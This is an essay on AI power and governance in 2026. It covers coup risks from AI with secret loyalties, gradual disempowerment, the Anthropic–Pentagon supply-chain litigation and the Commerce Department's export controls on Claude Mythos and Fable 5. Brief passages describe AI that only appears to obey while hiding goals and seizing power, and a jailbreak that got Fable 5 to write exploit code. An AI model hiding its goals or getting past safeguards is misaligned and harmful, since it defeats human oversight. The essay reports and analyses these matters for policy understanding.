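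After training, a developer can calculate a "hash" of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors can later check that the model in use has the same fingerprint. This detects changes made after the hash was calculated, but not a hidden loyalty the model already had. Davidson therefore suggests storing a copy of each model somewhere secure, so that future auditors can examine it with better methods. That might deter a chief executive from building in a loyalty that current tests would miss, since later tests might find it. It would also create another copy of the weights that could be stolen.

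Telling AI to obey the law is harder than it sounds, because a constitutional crisis is often a dispute about what the law is. AI that followed the intentions of whoever wrote its rules would give those people enormous power. AI that always deferred to a committee, or even a supreme court, would let that body stage a coup. AI that made its own judgements might accept a clever legal loophole. Forethought has no complete answer, and recommends testing systems on a very large number of unusual cases before anyone relies on them.

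Automated armies that always obey the law could also make bad governments permanent. Filan noted that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and Davidson agreed that even carefully written rules might prevent too much change. But any automated army will respond in some way if a state tries to secede or two people claim the presidency, even if its designers never considered how it should.

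Forethought also hopes that contracts will restrain governments, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. But it can punish the supplier for those terms, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

### If the AI does not obey the plotters

In all these plots, the AI does what the plotters want. Forethought also considers AI that only appears to obey. A president might believe he had trained an army of robots to obey him, when their AI was hiding goals of its own. His coup could still succeed at first, but the AI might later seize power for itself. Neither the developer, the state nor the president would then hold the advantage.

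Research that makes AI reliably obedient would prevent this outcome but not coups. Davidson told AXRP that it would mainly determine whether the president or the AI was in charge afterwards. It could even make a coup more likely if everyone knew the problem was solved, because a president would be unwise to give an army to an AI he knew was unreliable. Davidson also expects that people will be able to give AI secret loyalties before AI can hide its own goals without help, so human plotters may get their chance first.

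### Handing over control on purpose

People might also give AI control one decision at a time. Dean Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026) imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and decides where to invest. Human managers only slow it down, so the owners stop interfering. Competitors then have to do the same or lose business. If this happened throughout the economy, and then in government, people would lose control without any rebellion, even though each decision made sense by itself. Ball works for OpenAI but wrote the essay in his own name. He says that many people who work on AI privately consider this outcome inevitable, whether or not they like it, and he rejects it.

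Other researchers call a similar process "gradual disempowerment". CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* explains that people could also lose the skills they need to judge AI's work, and so approve whatever it proposes. A developer and its government might still legally own everything, but they would have little real power if neither could understand or reverse the decisions made in their name.

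In November 2026 this became a public argument between AI companies. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on a view supposedly common inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Safak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, unnamed sources said some employees believed that humans would and should safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Anthropic disputed this. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang had already spoken publicly in favour of human control. The report is weak evidence of what Anthropic intends, because the sources were unnamed and Altman and Wang run competing companies.

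Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dismissed as absurd the claim that he wants to "surrender human free will". In his reply, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing a country from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He supported automating many tasks, with limits where AI might improve too fast, take too many jobs or do safety research that people could not trust. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him.

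Amodei's distinction answers the charge that he wants AI to govern, but not Ball's argument that people lose control by delegating one task after another. Anthropic's own work shows how hard it is to say when delegation has gone too far. The company said in November that it did not expect Claude could safely build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Yet The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's codebase in September. People can supervise code they did not write, but they have more to check as Claude writes more of it.

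Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks that no company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence and that the only reliable alternative is not to build it. He discusses a proposal by Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, to use trustworthy AI to monitor other AI and keep dangerous systems from getting ahead. This would still require a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce. A company that slowed down alone could lose its lead, and a government that slowed its companies would worry about other countries. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, makes the more modest proposal that the government get regular reports on how much of AI development has been automated.

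## Can a developer refuse its own military?

Forethought's researchers hoped that a developer's contracts could restrain a government's use of AI. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which attack without a person approving each target. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both exclusions. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from all federal work and from every company that supplies the armed forces.

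### From trusted supplier to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out this history. The terms for the Pentagon's version, Claude Gov, were looser than the commercial terms and allowed its use for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

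Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it had no technical means of enforcing the two exclusions and depended on the Pentagon to keep to the contract. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, change the model or switch it off.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into all of the department's contracts for AI services. After that, Anthropic was asking for an exception to a general policy, and other suppliers might want the same exception.

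Dario Amodei gave a different reason for each exclusion. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models could remove his objection about weapons but would strengthen his objection about surveillance.

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon worsened after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. According to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the Maduro raid. The Pentagon cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a software supplier about the operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic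 had no objection, but defence officials had begun to doubt they could depend on Claude.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the exclusions.

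The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other work. It is unclear whether the president could use it to make an AI developer drop a contract term or retrain a model. Regulations under the Act let a company turn down a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. Hegseth chose the designation instead of using the Act, so the courts did not have to decide.

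### The ban and the replacement

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. He posted the order at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute gave him the power to impose that wider ban.

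OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information later published. He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was replacing his company. But if the contract followed Hegseth's January order, it let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for any lawful purpose. The safety layer would then be a technical check on what the models do, and would not limit what the Pentagon was entitled to ask of them.

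### Essential and dangerous at once

Judge Lin saw a contradiction in Hegseth's two threats. Using the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. The Pentagon's later conduct made her more doubtful. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, its negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using it.

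The two threats are partly compatible. An army that depends on a supplier has more reason to worry if that supplier seems unreliable, which could justify finding a second one quickly. But this worry does not explain the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic was a "hostile party" whose software might contain hidden backdoors, because an army that believed this would be unlikely to force the company to keep supplying it.

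### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth made two formal designations, both dated 3 March, under different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them separately. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under Section 4713 of Title 41 of the US Code go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the other designation, made under Section 3252 of Title 10, in Judge Lin's court in California, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements.

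| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage an IT product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two judges to one (25 September) |
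| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes, it violated due process | No, the error was harmless |

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Judge Lin held that Section 3252 is about covert sabotage, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon's original justification was a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. In the lawsuit, Anthropic gave evidence that it had no access to models running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government then changed its case, arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before anyone uses it in operations,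 and the Pentagon decides when to install one.

The Pentagon also skipped steps that were supposed to keep the decision impartial. Its own rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he mentioned none in his letters.

Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, which violates the First Amendment. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael's memo listed the company's conduct in the press as one reason its risk level had risen. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another AI supplier, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

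### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start, refusing in April to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

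In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. He reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that Section 4713 does not require a bad motive. RedState quotes him as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

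On this reasoning, it did not matter that Anthropic had no access to Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. Interference through training or updates is a more plausible danger than a remote off switch, because no test can cover every situation in a war. But the evidence that it had happened was weak. The court cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users, but in the incident described in the California record, the user was a public health agency with the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

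Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and had not meant it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that contractors would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports that she had told Anthropic's lawyer at the hearing in May that she saw no evidence of malice.

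The majority's reading could apply to almost any AI developer. Every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help making biological weapons, and any of these refusals could count as manipulation. A defence secretary would still have to find that the exclusion was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available. But if judges largely defer to the secretary on those points, a developer's main protection is the secretary's restraint.

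### Can both rulings stand?

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, because "any person" covers far more people than "an adversary", but their views of the government's motive are much harder to reconcile. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term. Lin concluded that the Pentagon had accepted similar restrictions for two years and raised a security concern only after the argument became public.

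Part of the difference may come from what each court was reviewing. Only Lin was ruling on Trump's order barring Anthropic from agencies with no military role and Hegseth's order trying to ban its private business with defence contractors. A refused contract term cannot easily explain either order, though it can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude and kept it out of its contractors' work for the military.

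On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, and that the court ignored direct evidence of retaliation. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

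On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

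In California, Lin's order is now a permanent injunction. The government had appealed her earlier, temporary injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Who should decide how an army uses AI?

Voters can remove a president who uses force badly, and Congress and the courts set limits on the armed forces. If a supplier adds its own limits, a software executive whom voters did not elect and cannot remove has a say in military policy. Commanders also need to know in advance that their equipment will work. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to an exclusion. If that is accurate, it was an alarming proposal for anyone planning an operation in which minutes matter.

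The problem would grow if many suppliers did the same, because an army that buys its satellites, chips and AI models from different companies would have to plan around each company's rules. Some companies might refuse for worse reasons than Anthropic's, such as protecting their sales in a rival country. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

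Anthropic can answer that a manufacturer often knows best when its product is unsafe. If an engine maker warned that an engine would fail at high altitude, a sensible air force would not treat the warning as an attempt to command its pilots. "Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because government lawyers usually decide first what the law allows, sometimes in secret, and a court may not review their decision for years. If AI lets an agency combine millions of records it already holds legally, the resulting surveillance might be lawful only because nobody had thought to prohibit it.

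Elected leaders can ordinarily decide how to fight without making a particular company help them, and a company can ordinarily decline the work without stopping anyone else from doing it. Amodei, for example, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The leaders' authority and the company's freedom to refuse conflict when an army already depends on the company, or when nobody else has an equivalent product. In February 2026 the Pentagon depended on Claude enough to need a transition period, but it had other suppliers. If only one developer had a decisive military capability, its refusal could amount to a veto.

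### Starlink in Ukraine

A private owner affected a military operation in September 2022. Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, but Starlink was not active near Crimea. Musk refused an urgent request to activate it there because he thought doing so would make SpaceX complicit in a major escalation of the war. The attack failed. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered the coverage switched off, but later corrected the account.

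Musk could influence the attack because the drones needed a live connection. Claude ran on the Pentagon's systems without one, so Anthropic could not have interrupted an operation in the same way. Hegseth's accusation that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military describes Musk's position in 2022 better than Amodei's in 2026. A developer would have much more power to interrupt operations if an army used the model through the developer's data centres, as most commercial customers do.

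Ukraine also had little leverage over SpaceX, an American company. The US government could have used its laws against SpaceX, but instead the Pentagon agreed in 2023 to pay for Starlink services in Ukraine. Such a contract gives a state some assurance of service before a battle begins, if the owner is willing to sign it.

### A bargaining example

An invented example shows how alternatives affect a negotiation. Suppose a state and a developer can create 100 units of value by working together. If they fail to agree, the state's fallback is 40 units from other sources, and the developer's is 10 from other work. Cooperation produces a surplus of 100 − 40 − 10 = 50. If they split the surplus equally, each gets its fallback plus 25, so the state gets 65 and the developer gets 35.

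If a rival supplier raises the state's fallback to 70, the surplus falls to 20, and an equal split gives the state 80 and the developer 20. The state could get the same result by threatening the developer's other business instead. If a penalty would reduce the developer's fallback from 10 to −20, the surplus is 80 and the final shares are again 80 and 20.

| Situation | State's fallback | Developer's fallback | State gets | Developer gets |
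|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | 40 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Rival supplier | 70 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Threatened penalty | 40 | −20 | 80 | 20 |

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and he threatened to cut Anthropic off from customers far beyond the Pentagon. These two tactics can have the same effect on the bargain, but the law treats them very differently. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could buy from OpenAI, and the lawsuits were largely about whether it could also punish Anthropic.

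The example assumes that the two sides can divide the value however they like, which is hard when a principle is at stake. Suppose the developer would lose 60 by accepting "any lawful use", through reduced trust, resignations and damage to its purpose. The deal would then create only 40, less than the two original fallbacks combined, so no price would satisfy both sides. With the threatened penalty, the fallbacks add up to only 20, so a deal would make sense again. Anthropic refused despite such a threat. In the example's terms, it must have expected either to lose more than 80 by giving in or the courts to remove much of the penalty.

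In February the Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude, which it was using in its operations. A developer has the most leverage during such a period and loses much of it once the military has found a replacement.

### What Anthropic lost and kept

Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer. The department set a 30 September deadline for ending all work with the company, according to Mondaq. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the department can also bar its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. Anthropic had already given up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations without getting an agreement.

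Anthropic kept most of its other business, and its total revenue continued to grow quickly during the dispute. It had told Lin's court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with questions and doubts. Lin's injunction blocks Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on private dealings. The Section 4713 designation applies to work on particular Pentagon contracts, so a defence contractor can still use Claude for unrelated commercial projects or its own office work.

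Anthropic also kept its two exclusions. Neither court ordered it to provide Claude without them, and the government did not carry out its threat to compel the company under the Defense Production Act.

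## Who decides who may use the most capable models?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what one customer could do with Claude. During the same months, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government were also working out who could use the most capable models. Anthropic made this decision itself in April. In June, the Commerce Department took control of the decision with a single letter, then returned most of that control 18 days later.

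### Developers choose their own users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but judged it too dangerous for general sale. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners at the launch, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

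No law determined which companies Anthropic included. Five of the eleven partners (Amazon, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) also had supply or investment deals with it. Including them was defensible, since much of the world's computing depends on their products, but a company that Anthropic left out could not appeal to any public authority.

The US government had to ask for access too. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the administration was seeking wider access to Mythos when Dario Amodei met officials at the White House on 17 April. Officials also objected to Anthropic's plan to give more companies access, citing security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. More users would presumably have left less capacity for federal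 agencies.

The White House objected to Anthropic's plan but did not order the company to drop it. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, roughly twice as many as in that plan. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions several weeks of work with the government beforehand, so officials may have influenced the list. But each new member had to meet Anthropic's own security requirements before it could use the model.

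OpenAI restricted one set of abilities rather than a whole model. On 1 September it said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules OpenAI wrote for itself. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version but has no power to block a release.

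### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had already released one underlying model as two products on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. The most important are "classifiers", smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

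A jailbreak is a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities. Anthropic believes that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so it tries to make the serious ones rare and hard to develop.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. The text published in News Times (2026) required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". A foreign person could be a user in Berlin, a student in Boston on a visa, or an Anthropic engineer.

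Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not restrict. Its older models stayed available.

### How one letter could do this

Lutnick used two features of American export law. The first is the "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department normally publishes its export rules, often after inviting comments. With such a letter, it privately tells a single company that it needs a licence, and the requirement applies at once. The department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

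The second is the deemed-export rule, which allowed the order to cover people inside the United States. If a chip maker in Texas shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule does not apply to US citizens and permanent residents, who do not count as foreign persons.

Very few officials had to agree to the "is informed" letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. S&P Global (2026) explains that the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval.

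### Why did the government act?

The official reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of this risk.

Most accounts trace the order to a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

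Anthropic said the researchers had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these tests are accurate, the jailbreak itself gave foreign spies almost nothing they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and it wanted its product back on sale.

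The government could also have had good reason to worry about a minor jailbreak. Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's abilities behind its safeguards, whereas Haiku 4.5 has no such abilities to unlock. A jailbreak that unlocks only routine work might help somebody find a more serious one. Whether that justified an immediate ban depends on how well the other safeguards worked, and the government has not published its evidence.

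Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such evaluations were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have changed its view after closer testing, or the officials who made the decision may have weighed the danger differently.

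Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, since the Pentagon had already designated it a supply-chain risk. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) to ask whether other models had the same abilities, whether he had judged them all by the same standard, and who in the administration would decide when to restore access.

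### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Capacity (2026) reports that about 100 American agencies and companies were approved. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), and for those few days he had the final say on who could use Anthropic's best cyber model.

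He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. He had not needed other departments' approval to impose the order, but Capacity reported on 29 June that Fable 5's return was still waiting for the Pentagon and the National Security Agency.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
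| 26–30 June | No customers | About 100 approved US agencies and companies |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with more to follow after talks with the government |

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99 percent of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests, so programmers paid for the extra security with more refusals during ordinary work. Anthropic made four further commitments to the government:

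- to give official testers early access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them
- to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse
- to do joint research and provide computing for government tests
- to work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for all frontier developers

It also proposed a way to score jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use, or was easy to find out about. According to Anthropic, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first two criteria. If the government adopted this scale, the developers would have written much of the test for when it should intervene.

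### Is using a model an export?

Someone who uses Fable 5 receives its answers but not its weights or source code. The Commerce Department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

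Lutnick's other legal grounds also fit the order poorly. One is a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, but he applied it to every foreign national. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and the House members asked whether he had skipped the consultation and public notice it requires.

The government has two plausible replies. The first is that if a rival can copy a model by collecting enough of its answers, which is called distillation, then giving access might amount to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives a reason to doubt this. The deemed-export rule does not cover the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

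Rozenshtein considers the other reply, that some of the model's answers could be exports. An answer containing a working cyberattack might count as controlled technology. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify banning all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop such answers. The legal argument would then depend on the same disputed facts as the argument about the jailbreak.

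Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible, and stronger than its case for the supply-chain designation. The Harvard essay called that authority novel and uncertain. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the order a week later.

### Voluntary rules with a threat behind them

Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system. Developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners for early access. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

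OpenAI had cooperated without a published order. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of customers, and it told officials who those customers were. It called this a "short-term step" towards a wider release and complained that such reviews were not sustainable. Companies could still legally decline the reviews, but Anthropic's experience gave them good reason to expect trouble if they did.

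This arrangement is fast and flexible, which is useful when officials discover a danger after a release. But developers cannot predict which flaws will lead to a ban, and officials can treat similar companies differently without explaining why. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that Congress sets out a fair and transparent process. Amodei had asked for protection against political favouritism days before the letter arrived.

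### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (also called SpaceXAI). iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised to monitor their models' abilities through strong internal controls, set up teams to do this, work with independent outside auditors, and have an independent committee oversee the teams.

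Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026) explains in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it does not create legally binding rules. Courts enforce statutes, regulations and contracts, and a voluntary promise of this kind is normally none of these. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so the government might still have an indirect remedy against a company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord.

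The companies met administration officials again on 3 December and agreed that each would form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January.

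Under these commitments, a company's directors would learn more about its models, and outside auditors could catch problems that staff had missed or ignored. But the companies hire the auditors, and the standards are internal. None of the four commitments gives the government a say in who may use a model. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

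### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's AI policy. "Super intelligence" is his term for AI, and the task force's work covers today's models. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to Hindustan Times, the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance are members. Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

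Several of these people had already sided against Anthropic, so its competitors may expect a friendlier hearing than it does. The membership is also weighted towards security agencies. Hindustan Times names neither Lutnick nor anyone from CAISI among the members, although the Commerce Department issued the June order and CAISI, which is part of the department, is the government's main AI testing centre.

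The force started work in mid-October and has 120 days to report to the president, so its report is due in February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its subjects include AI risks to banks, energy and water supplies, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the possible harm from too much regulation. It will also consider whether the law should require laboratories to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

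The force can recommend such rules but cannot enact them. Clayton nevertheless calls the government "the cop on the beat" and said in October that developers are responsible when their AI hacks a website, according to MeriTalk (2026). The Justice Department set up a separate task force on 5 November to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraud.

### Congress after the November elections

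Democrats won control of both houses in November, with at least 250 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. These figures come from Rob Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Wiblin presents the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants AI development to slow down, so he has a stake in how much Congress can do.

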